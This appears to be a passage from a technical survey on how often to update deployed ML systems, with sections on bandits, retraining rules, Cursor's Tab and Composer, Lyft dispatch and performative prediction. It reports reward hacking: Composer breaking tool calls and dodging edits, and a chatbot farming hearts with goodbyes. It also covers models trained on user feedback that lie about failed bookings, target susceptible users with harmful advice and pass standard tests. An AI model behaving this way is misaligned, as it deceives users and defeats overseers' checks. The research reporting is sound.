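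Regret in bandits also increases when the difficulty of the problem is unknown. *The Adaptivity Barrier in Batched Nonparametric Bandits* (2025) considers learners without information about how clearly the best option stands out from the rest. With a fixed, small number of updates, their regret is larger than it would be with that information, by a factor that grows as a power of T. The extra regret essentially disappears once the number of updates exceeds about log log T.

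If actions also affect later situations, as in general reinforcement learning, the number of policy changes needed can still be large. Qiao, Yin and colleagues (2022) show in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with loglog(T) Switching Cost* that about HSA log log T changes are sufficient and necessary for regret that grows as √T, where H is the number of decisions in an episode, S the number of possible states and A the number of actions. With 10 decisions, 100 states and five actions, HSA is already 5,000. In *Towards Deployment-Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2022) instead ask how few policies a developer must deploy to find a good one if each deployment can collect a large batch of data, and they also prove lower limits on that number that no algorithm can beat.

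Often the team can't choose the update times at all, because outcomes arrive when a trial reports or a quality check finishes. Qiao and Wu (2026), in *Adversarially Batched Online Learning*, analyze schedules imposed from outside. When rewards come from fixed distributions, waiting costs little as long as no gap between updates is much longer than all the time before it. Doubling satisfies this condition. But when rewards can change arbitrarily, the unavoidable regret in their main settings grows with the square root of the sum of the squared gaps:

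| Schedule over a million steps | Square root of the sum of squared gaps |
|---|---|
| Update at every step | 1,000 |
| Update every 100 steps | 10,000 |
| Update at doubling times | about 564,000 |

The doubling schedule therefore guarantees almost nothing in a hostile environment, since the total loss can't exceed a million anyway. A spam filter whose opponents can see when it was last updated is closer to this case than to the stable one. Even these figures understate the problem of drift, because Qiao and Wu compare the learner with the best single action over the whole period rather than with actions that change as the environment does.

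### A budget for harmful updates

The square-root rule treats p as fixed, but the risk of a harmful update also depends on how long the team waits. A candidate trained on one more day of data is almost the same as the incumbent, and chance largely decides which is better. After three more months, an improvement is much more likely. Zhou, Li and Zhu (2026) design update schedules around this fact in *Safe Meta-Policy Design with Risk Control*.

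In their setting, a learner produces one candidate per period for T periods, and the team decides in advance which candidates it will release. A medical device maker is in a similar position when it has to describe planned changes to a regulator before making them. The team wants to maximize average performance while keeping the expected number of harmful updates within a budget ε. If ε = 0.1, a company running ten such deployments should expect at most one harmful update across all ten.

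Zhou and colleagues treat the choice of update schedule as a route-finding problem. Each candidate policy is a point, numbered by the period in which it was trained. An arrow from point 2 to point 4 means using candidate 2 in periods 2 and 3, then replacing it with candidate 4. The arrow has a reward, the expected performance of candidate 2 over those two periods, and a risk, the probability that candidate 4 is worse than candidate 2. A schedule is a path from the first point to the end. Its total reward is the sum of the rewards along the path, and its total risk is the sum of the risks, which equals the expected number of harmful updates.

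The estimates come from records of earlier training runs. If candidate 4 did worse than candidate 2 in 40 of 400 runs, the arrow's risk is 0.1. A computer then works through the points in order and stores the best reward for reaching each one at every level of accumulated risk. From these stored values, it finds the best path that stays within the budget.

#### Why strictness is cheap and noise is expensive

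To find out what the best schedules look like, Zhou and colleagues model the performance of successive candidates as a random walk with an upward trend. Let μ be the average improvement per period and σ the size of the random variation. The probability that a candidate is worse than one trained h periods earlier is

Φ(−(μ/σ)√h),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With μ/σ = 0.5, the risk is 31% after one period, 13% after five and about 0.3% after 30. The best interval is approximately

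h ≈ (1/I)[log(T/ε) − 1.5 log log(T/ε)], with I = μ²/2σ²,

plus a term that stays bounded as T/ε grows. For T = 1,000 and μ/σ = 0.5, tightening the budget tenfold, from ε = 0.1 to ε = 0.01, lengthens the waits from about 47 periods to about 63, ignoring the bounded term. That term is not small at this scale: solving the risk constraint numerically gives waits of about 30 and 44 periods. By either calculation, a tenfold stricter budget adds around 15 periods to each wait.

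Noise affects the interval much more than the budget does. The interval depends on the square of μ/σ, so a learner whose improvements are half as reliable has to wait about four times as long. A team that wants to update more often at the same risk would therefore gain more from making training steadier than from loosening the budget.

#### Simulated patients and a stroke trial

Zhou and colleagues tested the method on simulated patients, with a learner that decides whom to treat. They ran it 400 times on 300 patients each and kept a candidate after every five patients, or 60 per run. When the outcomes contained little noise and the budget was 0.01, their schedule captured 82% of the gain from releasing every candidate, while the best fixed interval captured 53%. Their schedule did better because it placed most updates in the first half of the run, when the learner was improving fastest.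 With very noisy outcomes, no worthwhile update fit within a budget below about 0.2.

The second test used records from the International Stroke Trial, which randomly assigned patients to receive aspirin or not. The learner had to decide which patients should get aspirin so that they would be alive and independent six months later. Zhou and colleagues resampled the records of 19,285 patients into 500 streams, after setting aside a fifth of the patients for evaluation. They trained the first candidate in each stream on 4,000 patients and added 250 for each new one, up to 46 candidates. The least risky worthwhile update had a 43% chance of being harmful. Releasing every candidate would have produced about 22.5 harmful updates out of 45, no better than chance. Any strict budget would therefore mean keeping the first policy. More data seems to have improved the treatment rule very little after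 the first 4,000 patients. When that happens, frequent updating exposes patients to risk for almost no benefit.

These results are somewhat biased in the method's favor, because Zhou and colleagues used the same estimates to choose the schedules and to score them. They also shuffled the order of the patients, so the stroke data can't show how well the method works when conditions change over time.

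The theory has the same gap because it assumes that all the data comes from one unchanging population, so an old policy misses improvements but never gets worse. If the population drifted, waiting to update would do more harm than the theory implies, and past training runs would be a less reliable guide to future ones. A typical company also has only one history of its model, not 400. Resampling that history produces more streams, but they aren't independent, as Zhou and colleagues point out.

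Their budget also counts harmful updates without weighing severity, so a budget of 0.01 treats a tiny drop in accuracy the same as a dangerous failure. In the low-noise simulation, releasing every candidate caused about 25 harmful updates out of 59, yet the policy still got much better overall, so many of the setbacks must have been small. The pL term in the square-root rule accounts for severity, but it requires an estimate of L, which the counting approach doesn't need.

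### Deciding from a handful of past versions

Few teams know their d, their learning curve or their μ/σ. What they usually have is a record of how several earlier versions performed. Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, show how to make the decision from about that much information. They add up two costs over a planning period of T steps:

total cost = c × (number of retrains) + sum of the error rates of the version in use.

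Here c is the cost of one retraining, including staff time and validation, divided by the cost of getting every prediction wrong for one step. An earlier paper, *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (2023), also weighed retraining against a "staleness cost", but its method, CARA, assumes that the data changes very little.

An upper bound on the number of retrains can show, without any forecasting, that a team should not retrain. Let T be the number of periods in the plan, c the cost of a retrain measured in periods of entirely wrong predictions, and g the largest difference in error between two successive versions tested on the same data. The best schedule contains at most T − √(c/g) retrains. Suppose a team plans 12 months ahead, successive monthly versions never differ in error by more than one percentage point, and a retrain costs as much as 1.44 months of entirely wrong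 predictions. The limit is 12 − √(1.44/0.01) = 0, so the team should not retrain during those 12 months.

In other cases, the method forecasts the error of current and future versions. The main experiments start with records from about seven past periods, which show how each version performed on later data. A linear regression makes the forecasts, each with a range of uncertainty, from when a version is trained, when it will be used, the gap between those dates, and how far the data has shifted. At every step, the method compares the total cost of retraining now with that of keeping the current version. It uses the 95th percentile of each cost, a fairly pessimistic estimate, and retrains only if retraining has the lower figure.

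The table shows results on Australian electricity price records, where the model predicted whether the price would rise or fall. ADWIN is the drift detector that did poorly in Dasari's simulations. The last row shows the best schedule someone could choose if they knew the future.

| Rule | Retrains when c = 0.9 | Total cost | Retrains when c = 0.1 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADWIN (5% threshold) | 1.0 | 3.27 | 1.0 | 2.47 |
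| CARA | 0.0 | 2.78 | 0.3 | 2.73 |
| Regol and colleagues' forecasts | 0.1 | 2.69 | 2.5 | 2.24 |
| Perfect foresight | 0.0 | 2.68 | 5.6 | 1.93 |

The detector makes the same decisions at both retraining costs because it doesn't take cost into account. The forecasting method almost matches perfect foresight when the retraining cost is high. When the retraining cost is low, the method retrains less than half as often as it should but still has the lowest overall cost of the practical rules. Across a range of values of c, it came first on six of seven datasets, although its lead over CARA was negligible on some, such as fake restaurant reviews. Errors in estimating c made little difference.

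These experiments also give some reason to doubt that retraining on a fixed schedule generally beats using a drift detector, as it did in Dasari's 3,933 runs. The drift detector ADWIN, with a 5% threshold, had a lower total cost on six of the seven datasets than the version of CARA that retrains at a fixed frequency chosen from past data. The two studies penalize false alarms differently. Dasari capped the number of retrains, while Regol and colleagues add a cost for each retrain and let the rule keep retraining.

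The method suits a business that finds out fairly soon whether its predictions were right. Three of the method's developers worked on risk models at Block, which runs the payment service Cash App. *When to Retrain a Machine Learning Model* notes that malicious users of Cash App keep changing their behavior, and forecasts based on past decline can't anticipate a tactic that nobody has used before. The lender, however, lacks results for the latest versions of its loan scorer, and those results would be the most useful for estimating how fast the current version is losing accuracy.

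## How live feedback becomes an update

An update schedule is limited by the feedback available when each update is due. Cursor has described two systems that learn from live users, Tab and Composer, in enough detail to follow them from one version to the next. Lyft has done the same for the system it uses to match drivers with riders.

### From a keystroke to a new version of Tab

The simplified reward for Tab (0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for silence) leaves out two things that count in practice, according to Jackson and colleagues: the size of a suggestion, and the chance to jump elsewhere in the code and suggest more. They turn the scores into changes to the model with a policy-gradient method, which needs the model to act partly at random so that training can find out which actions earn more. The size of each change comes from the policy gradient theorem:

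∇J(θ) = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π_θ(a | s)].

J is the average reward, θ the model's weights, s the state of the programmer's code, a the action and R its reward. The left side is the direction to move the weights that raises J fastest. Calculating it directly would require knowing how programmers would react to every possible suggestion. But the right side is an average over suggestions the model has actually made, so Cursor can estimate it from its logs.

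A version with a single parameter shows what the formula does. Suppose the model shows a certain suggestion with probability q, and programmers accept it with probability p. Each showing moves q by an amount proportional to the reward divided by q, and silence moves nothing, since its reward is zero. The average push on q is therefore

q × [0.75p − 0.25(1 − p)] / q = p − 0.25.

So q rises if programmers accept the suggestion more than 25% of the time and falls if they accept it less often. The system doesn't have to calculate p for this to happen. If q reaches zero, learning stops, so q stays at zero even if programmers later come to want the suggestion.

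After an update, Cursor sends the new checkpoint to users and collects their reactions for the next one. The cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 updates a day. The model trained this way makes 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accept them at a 28% higher rate, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01). The gain is fewer interruptions. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, then for every 100 suggestions the old model made, rejections fell from 70 to about 49. Jackson and colleagues don't compare this model with one trained on the same reward at longer intervals, so the result is good evidence for learning from users but provides little evidence about the effect of the two-hour cycle.

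### Why the data has to come from the current version

Cursor keeps the cycle short because the formula only holds for on-policy data, meaning data generated by the same version of the policy that is being trained. An invented example shows what goes wrong otherwise. Tab can offer completion A, which programmers accept 35% of the time, or completion B, which they accept 65% of the time. The average rewards are 0.10 and 0.40, so training should favor B. The current version offers each half the time, but the logs come from an older version that offered A 90% of the time. In those logs, A contributes 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.09 to the average reward per request and B only 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so the update pushes the model towards A, the worse completion.

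A standard correction weights each logged example by how much more or less likely the current version is to produce it than the version that logged it. Here, every A would count 0.56 times and every B five times, and the average would be correct. But the estimate becomes noisier because a few rare examples dominate it. PPO, a widely used training method, applies such weights but caps them. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) points out that in practice PPO usually takes only a few steps before it needs fresh data.

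This pressure to release frequently is unrelated to drift. Behdin and colleagues, who count Tab among the successes of continual learning, acknowledge that it needs on-policy data because of the chosen method, not because the world changes. Tab would need fresh data even if programmers and their code stayed the same. If another method can use older data, much of the case for a two-hour cycle disappears.

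Lanchantin and colleagues, most of them at Meta, tested how much worse a language model performs when it learns from responses written by an older version of itself. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, with a program checking the answers, and separately on ordinary user requests, with a second model scoring the responses. One copy of the model wrote the responses and another learned from them. They varied how many training steps passed before they updated the first copy to match the second. Their main method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which takes two responses to the same prompt and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse. Unlike a plain policy gradient, DPO doesn't assume that the current model wrote the responses.

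| How often the writing copy was refreshed | Accuracy on mathematics (Math500) | Win rate on user requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model, no training | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Never (offline) | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| Every 100 steps | 58.9% | Training too unstable |
| Every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Every 5 steps | Not reported | 78.7% |
| Every step (online) | 58.7% | 83.1% |

Never refreshing is clearly worse, especially on user requests. But refreshing every ten steps kept about 95% of the advantage of online over offline training on those requests, and in mathematics, refreshing only every 100 steps made no visible difference. The mathematics scores have standard errors of 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the order of the last few rows means little. Ten of Tab's steps take 15 to 20 hours, so if the finding carried over to Tab, Cursor could release once a day and use the time saved for testing.

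The result may not carry over completely, because the study used one fairly small model and its rewards came from fixed programs, not from people whose reactions vary. DPO also needs two ranked responses to the same prompt, while a programmer sees one suggestion at a time. Fresh data also brought problems. In mathematics, the model's choice of words became steadily less varied under every schedule except offline training, where the measurement could have missed it. This loss of variety leaves a method that learns by trying alternatives with less to learn from.

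Fresh responses don't have to go to live users either. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict whether a user of Meta's chatbot would mark a response with a heart. The model could then predict reactions to responses written by new versions of the chatbot. Across ten past versions, the average prediction correlated at 0.95 with the rate of hearts in live tests. A developer can therefore collect feedback from the public, do the fast on-policy learning offline, and release the result when it is ready. During the offline learning, however, there are no real reactions to correct the predictor when it is wrong.

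### Composer's five-hour cycle

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, edits files and runs commands instead of completing a line. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson and colleagues explain that a computer is easy to simulate but the person giving it instructions is not, and any error in simulating that person carries over into the training. In Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, who leads research on Composer 2, says that a model can sometimes detect a fake environment and then try things that it wouldn't do in production.

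In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues described the alternative. The Cursor editor records what users do with Composer's work, and a data pipeline turns billions of tokens (word fragments) from the current checkpoint into rewards. After training, the new checkpoint must pass evaluation suites, including Cursor's own benchmark of software engineering tasks. The whole cycle takes five hours, which is short enough to keep the data fully or almost fully on-policy. They also want on-policy data because training on older data would be more likely to reinforce a behavior past the point where it helps.

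Cursor tested the result on Composer 1.5 behind Auto, the setting in which Cursor picks the model, using an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen users. Edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and waiting time fell by 10.3%. These improvements are modest, but the measures are better than Tab's acceptance rate. A programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later, while an edit that stays in the codebase has survived at least some further work.

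The five-hour cycle doesn't apply to every later version. In late April 2026, a user complained on Cursor's forum that Composer 2 had gone from excellent to useless in three days, and blamed the constant updates. Someone apparently on Cursor's staff replied in *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026) that Composer 2 was not retrained every five hours and that its checkpoint was static. They attributed the problems to a bug, some empty responses, a usage limit and a very long conversation. The user had noticed a real problem but got the cause wrong, which affects how much a developer can learn from complaints.

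### Broken tool calls and convenient questions

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to measure. Jackson and colleagues describe two cases in Composer, both caused by outcomes that the reward did not count.

To read a file or run a command, Composer has to write a tool call in a set format. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to break its calls deliberately on tasks it was likely to fail. Suppose a success scored 1 and a failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt would score 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call would score 0, which is better. A simple policy-gradient update would never have reinforced broken calls directly. But each failed attempt would have made attempting less likely, and because the probabilities of all possible actions add up to one,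 broken calls would have become more likely. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as failures. Tab's score of zero for silence works in the same way, except that Cursor wanted Tab to stay silent when its chances were poor.

The other case is harder to fix because the behavior is often right. Part of Composer's reward depends on the edits it makes, and it can't lose reward for code it hasn't written, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Cursor wants such questions when a request is ambiguous, so it couldn't simply penalize them. But nothing in the reward would have pushed Composer back toward editing, and without a change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized.

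### When users don't notice

Jackson and colleagues accept that reward hacking is a bigger risk with live users than in simulation, but they think it is "harder for the model to get away with". A cheat in a simulation produces a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report". They add the condition that the reward must truly capture what users want, but a reward hack is by definition a case where it doesn't.

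Their own example doesn't fit the claim very well, because monitoring exposed the clarifying questions. Any one question might have looked sensible to the programmer who got it, and the problem was visible only in the rate across many users.

Han and colleagues trained three versions of Meta's chatbot on a mixture of helpfulness, safety and predicted heart reactions from users, with weights of 0 (the baseline), 0.1 and 0.3 on the hearts. They chose hearts because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to still be active in the second week. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version with a weight of 0.3 got 28% more hearts than the baseline, but its helpfulness score fell by 16%. People tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and the model had learned to get hearts by saying goodbye. The word "bye" appeared in 2.8% of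 its messages, up from 0.72%, and in some conversations it said goodbye at every turn to a user who hadn't left. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions. Judged by hearts alone, this version was a success, and the researchers discovered the pattern by reading its responses. The version with a weight of 0.1 got 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, lost 4% in helpfulness and didn't repeat goodbyes in this way.

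Users also can't report errors they can't see. Han and colleagues' predictor of hearts was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, presumably because many users can't tell either. In programming, the amount to check is growing. *Cursor's 18-Month Data Shows Vibe Coding's Real State* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that the number of lines in each pull request, a proposed change to a shared codebase, rose 2.5 times in a year. A user may not read line 900, and if a flaw there causes a failure three months later, the model will already have been trained on the reward for that edit. Users may also reward flattery, as OpenAI found with the sycophantic GPT-4o update it withdrew in 2025.

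So live users catch some hacks, mainly those that obstruct their task. A broken tool call that leaves the job undone annoys people immediately. Cursor's argument gives little reassurance about hacks that users find pleasant, rarely encounter individually, or can't see because they are too deep in the work. For those, someone has to monitor measures that are not part of the reward.

### Matching drivers and riders at Lyft

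Lyft's system learns a much smaller thing than a language model's weights. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe how it estimates V(s), the amount that an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the following hours. If one driver who starts in Oakland at 7 am goes on to earn $300 and another earns $150, the value of being in Oakland at 7 am is $225. After each trip, the system updates its estimate:

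V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γ^d V(s′) − V(s)].

Here r is the fare, s′ is the place and time at which the trip ends, γ^d is a discount for the trip's length d, and α is the step size. Suppose Oakland's current value is $225, a ride from there to San Francisco pays $45, and a driver who arrives in San Francisco can expect another $200 after the discount. The trip is worth 45 + 200 − 225 = $20 more than expected, so with α = 0.1 the value of Oakland rises by $2 to $227. If the driver sits idle, the fare is zero and the value drops slightly every four seconds.

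Every few seconds, Lyft collects all waiting riders and free drivers and picks the set of matches with the highest total value, where the value of a match is essentially that $20. A low fare to an airport short of drivers can therefore be worth more than a higher fare to a place where the driver is unlikely to find another rider. The matching optimizer stays fixed while the values change. Each value is a sum of simple terms for location, time and vehicle type. Azagirre and colleagues decided against a deep neural network because it wouldn't be transparent enough to use in real time for something so central to the business.

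The true value of sending a driver to San Francisco depends on everything the driver earns afterwards, which takes hours to find out. The formula uses the current estimate V(s′) in place of those later earnings, so the system can learn as soon as it has the match and its fare. On New Year's Eve in Miami, when drivers were scarce, the estimates rose above those of the previous week and came back down some days later. An error in V(s′) can spread to the estimates for every place from which drivers travel to that location.

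Lyft couldn't test this with an ordinary A/B test. If the new algorithm moves drivers to where riders will need them, riders matched by the old algorithm benefit too, and the difference between the groups disappears. Lyft instead used switchback experiments, which switch a whole region from one algorithm to the other. It chose the first algorithm at random, alternated each period, and reversed the order the following week, so that both algorithms ran at the same times of the week, such as Monday morning. Just after a switch, drivers are still where the previous algorithm left them, so Lyft discarded the data around each switch. Such effects may persist indefinitely and reach other drivers nearby, according to *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* (2022), which simulates dispatching with New York taxi records.

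After a switch to the new algorithm, most measures took two to three hours to settle, so each test period had to last more than four hours. A week has 168 one-hour periods but at most 42 four-hour periods, so the test had to run for a month across all of Lyft's regions. Requests that Lyft could not match with a driver fell by 13%, rider cancellations fell by 3%, and five-star ratings rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the extra revenue at over $30 million a year.

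Lyft compared its online method with an older algorithm that didn't look ahead at all, so the gains that Behdin and colleagues attribute to adapting online could come from valuing a driver's future, from updating that value in real time, or from both. Uber's *Reinforcement Learning for Modeling Marketplace Balance* (2025) gives a reason to take the first explanation seriously. Uber also learns the value of a driver's position, but with a neural network retrained offline every week. Its matching system relies less on the network's estimates if their accuracy drops. In switchback tests, drivers' earnings rose by 0.52% and rider cancellations fell by 2.2%, not far from Lyft's 3%. The two companies had different starting points, so these figures don't settle which method is better, but weekly updates seem to provide a good part of the benefit. Uber still names delayed feedback as a key problem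 and is exploring real-time learning to address it.

### What the feedback has to provide

In all of these systems, feedback arrives within seconds or hours, and that delay determines what faster updating can achieve. Suppose that reliable feedback takes D days and the team updates every h days. Even a perfectly trained policy then reflects conditions from, on average, D + h/2 days earlier. For Tab, D is close to zero, so nearly all the staleness comes from the update schedule and can be removed by shortening it. For the loan scorer, D is at least 365. Moving from quarterly to daily updates would reduce the average age of the lender's information from about 410 days to about 365, an 11% improvement that would require 90 times as many releases.

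After three months of punctual payments, the lender could apply Lyft's method by using the default rate of older loans that had reached the same stage as a stand-in for the final result. This provides some information earlier, but the stand-in comes from borrowers of an earlier period. If drift has changed what happens in months four to twelve, the update reinforces the old mistake. Lyft has less of this problem because it can correct a wrong value within hours, once the next drivers to arrive in San Francisco show what the location is worth.

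Volume is the other obvious difference. If an event has probability p, then to detect a relative change of δ between two versions, a team needs roughly

n = 8(1 − p)/(pδ²)

cases under each version, taking two standard errors as the bar. For a 10% change, that means 2,400 suggestions at an acceptance rate of 25%, about 15,000 loans at a default rate of 5%, and about 800,000 messages if only one in a thousand gets a heart. These numbers are low, since a true change of exactly that size would clear the bar only half the time. Han and colleagues' million prompts per version were barely enough to confirm the 9.7% rise in hearts. At Tab's volume of requests, 2,400 suggestions take only seconds to collect. A lender might need years, by which time the first loans in the sample would describe a different population.

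The lender gets a better signal than Cursor, because a default is the outcome the lender cares about, whereas an accepted suggestion is only a hint that the code was good. But the lender never finds out whether an applicant it turned down would have repaid, just as Cursor never finds out whether a programmer would have accepted a suggestion that Tab withheld. Cursor can have Tab show a few doubtful suggestions at random and learn from the reactions, which irritates programmers only briefly. To learn the same way, a lender would have to make loans it expects to lose money on.

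Agents that work alone for hours have several of these weaknesses at once. Composer's users now usually respond within an hour of an edit. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer as tasks get longer, but also clearer, because the user will judge a complete result. Such feedback is clearer about whether the result works, but it helps less with deciding which of the agent's actions to reinforce. When Cursor introduced Composer 2.5, it wrote that assigning credit is getting harder because a single run can span hundreds of thousands of tokens, and one score at the end has to cover all of them.

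Long tasks also make it hard to combine fast releases with on-policy data. If Cursor releases a checkpoint every five hours and a task takes eight, the checkpoint that started the task is out of date before the user has judged its work. To stay on-policy, the company would have to release less often. Projects, a feature that Cursor launched in September 2026, is built for much longer work. In *Introducing Projects*, Robbins and Lindh describe a coordinating agent that keeps track of months of work, delegates to thousands of other agents and carries out recurring tasks without a prompt. The user sees very few of the individual actions. If an agent weakens a failing test so that it passes, the feature looks finished, the user is satisfied, and the update makes the shortcut more likely next time.

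## Feedback shaped by the policy, by other agents or by attackers

A coding agent can shape its own feedback by weakening the test it is rewarded for passing. A loan scorer can shape its feedback without any cheating. If it rates an applicant as risky, the lender charges a higher interest rate, and the larger payments make default more likely. The next version of the scorer then learns from those defaults that such applicants are risky. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) uses this example and calls such predictions performative because they change the outcomes they predict. To the lender, the change looks like ordinary drift, and the usual response is to retrain.

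### When retraining settles and when it runs away

Perdomo and colleagues write D(θ) for the distribution of data that arises while a model with parameters θ is in use. Retraining picks the parameters with the lowest average loss ℓ on the data that the previous model generated:

θ_{t+1} = argmin_θ E_{z∼D(θ_t)} ℓ(z; θ).

A model is performatively stable if it is already the best model for the data it generates, so that retraining returns the same model.

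Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data can shift when the parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises around the best model, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. If each of two models is retrained on the data it generates, the distance between them is multiplied by at most εβ/γ. When ε < γ/β, this factor is below 1, so each retrain brings the model closer to a single stable model and the sequence converges on it. When ε ≥ γ/β, retraining may never converge.

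Suppose a lender predicts a single default rate θ for a group of borrowers and uses it to set their interest rate, and the group then defaults at a rate of 4% + εθ. Under squared-error loss, γ equals β, so the threshold is ε = 1.

| Version | Predicted default rate, ε = 0.5 | Predicted default rate, ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 7.0% | 14.6% |
| 4 | 7.5% | 21.5% |
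| 5 | 7.8% | 29.8% |
| Long run | 8.0% | Keeps rising until the formula breaks down |

The weaker loop settles at 8%, where the prediction is accurate, but only 4% of these borrowers would default if the predictions had no effect. The loss measures only prediction error, so a lender who monitors accuracy will see the model improve while its interest rates double the number of defaults.

Feedback loops can also make a model's predictions swing back and forth. Perdomo and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 0 whenever the model predicts at least one half, and 1 otherwise, so retraining alternates between 0 and 1 forever. A navigation app would similarly alternate between two roads if each day it sent every driver to whichever was emptier the day before.

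Offline batching does not remove these problems. The theorem already assumes ideal offline retraining, with unlimited data from the deployed model and a complete refit before each release. Batching does delay the runaway case, because the prediction grows once per release. A lender's prediction reaches 29.8% after four years of yearly releases, or after one year of quarterly releases if the outcomes arrive in time. Releasing less often gives the lender more time to notice the problem, but also keeps borrowers under each bad version for longer.

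The theorem needs a loss with a single, sharply curved minimum, which large neural networks generally don't have. Without that curvature, retraining can fail to converge however small ε is. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the condition but guarantees only a weaker kind of stability. If a learner's average loss approaches that of the best fixed model on the same data, a version drawn at random from those it has deployed is close to stable on average, however strongly the data respond. The individual versions may keep changing, so the latest one may not be stable. The guarantee also requires many deployments, a number that *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce.

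### Deploying after every update or after many

A learner that receives one example at a time can update its parameters without deploying them. In *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues (2020) compare two schedules. Greedy deployment deploys the updated model after every example, while lazy deployment makes many updates on data gathered under the currently deployed model before replacing it. Both converge to the stable model if ε < γ/β, but at different speeds.

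The lender's formula shows why. With ε = 0.2, the stable prediction is 5%, and the average pull on the current prediction is 0.8 times its distance from 5%, so greedy updates reach it quickly. With ε = 0.9, the stable prediction is 40% and the pull is only a tenth of the distance, but each outcome is as noisy as before, so greedy updates approach 40% slowly. Lazy deployment averages out most of the noise before each release, so each release reliably removes a tenth of the remaining distance, and 22 releases remove 90% of the initial distance.

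Lazy deployment also needs fewer releases for the same precision, but more data. Greedy deployment needs examples and releases in proportion to 1/δ to reduce the expected squared distance from the stable model to δ. For δ = 0.01, that is 100 of each, ignoring constants. A lazy schedule that collects k² examples before its k-th release needs about 10 releases and nearly 400 examples.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues found the same pattern in a simulation of applicants who change details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. The threshold γ/β was about 0.01. Greedy deployment did better at ε = 0.001, and lazy deployment did much better at ε = 100, which is far outside the range the theorems cover. So a policy can update constantly if it barely affects its own data, but does better with batches if the effect is strong.

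This advantage of batching rests on the assumption that people respond to a new model at once and always in the same way. Outside drift complicates it further. In *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the guarantee for greedy deployment holds if outside forces move the stable model by amounts that shrink faster than 1/t, and the bound for lazy deployment grows with the total of those movements. If the economy shifts the stable model by the same amount every month, neither result shows that the lender will catch up.

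### Models that learn which users to manipulate

A chatbot trained on user approval scores higher whenever it gets users to approve, by whatever means, whereas a loan scorer earns no reward for changing its borrowers. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested the effects of this incentive, with language models simulating the users. Starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, they repeatedly collected conversations with the latest version, picked out those that the simulated users rated especially well or badly, and trained the model on them.

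The model learned harmful behavior within a few rounds. In one setting, a trip-booking tool failed without the user seeing it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In therapy-style conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who rewarded encouragement.

Even when only 2% of the users in the therapy setting rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to recognize them from their background and gave harmful advice almost only to them. Good feedback from the other 98% didn't prevent this, because treating the two groups differently earned the most reward. A tester who read 100 random conversations would expect to find two with susceptible users, and would have a 13% chance of finding none (0.98^100 ≈ 0.13). The model scored the same on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity as it had before training.

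The countermeasures were disappointing. Filling up to 75% of the training data with safety examples did little to change the behavior but improved scores on those tests, which made the problem harder to detect. Removing conversations that a second model judged harmful helped in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the lies, but the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for instance by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

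All of this happened in batches, since every round trained on a complete set of logged conversations. The main weakness of the evidence is that it relies on simulated users, who may react more crudely than real users.

Later evidence from deployed systems is milder but points the same way. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the GPT-4o update OpenAI withdrew had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward. OpenAI had trained the update offline. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small live test seemed to like the model. But the live test measured user approval, so it shared the bias of the ratings used in training. Only some expert testers thought that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI changed several things at once and believes that they acted in combination, so the sycophancy can't be attributed to the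 ratings alone.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined real user ratings of conversations with Anthropic's model Claude and found that users gave favorable ratings, at least in the short term, to conversations with the potential to disempower them. The ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer. The finding is therefore evidence of a bad incentive, but not evidence that a model has already learned from it.

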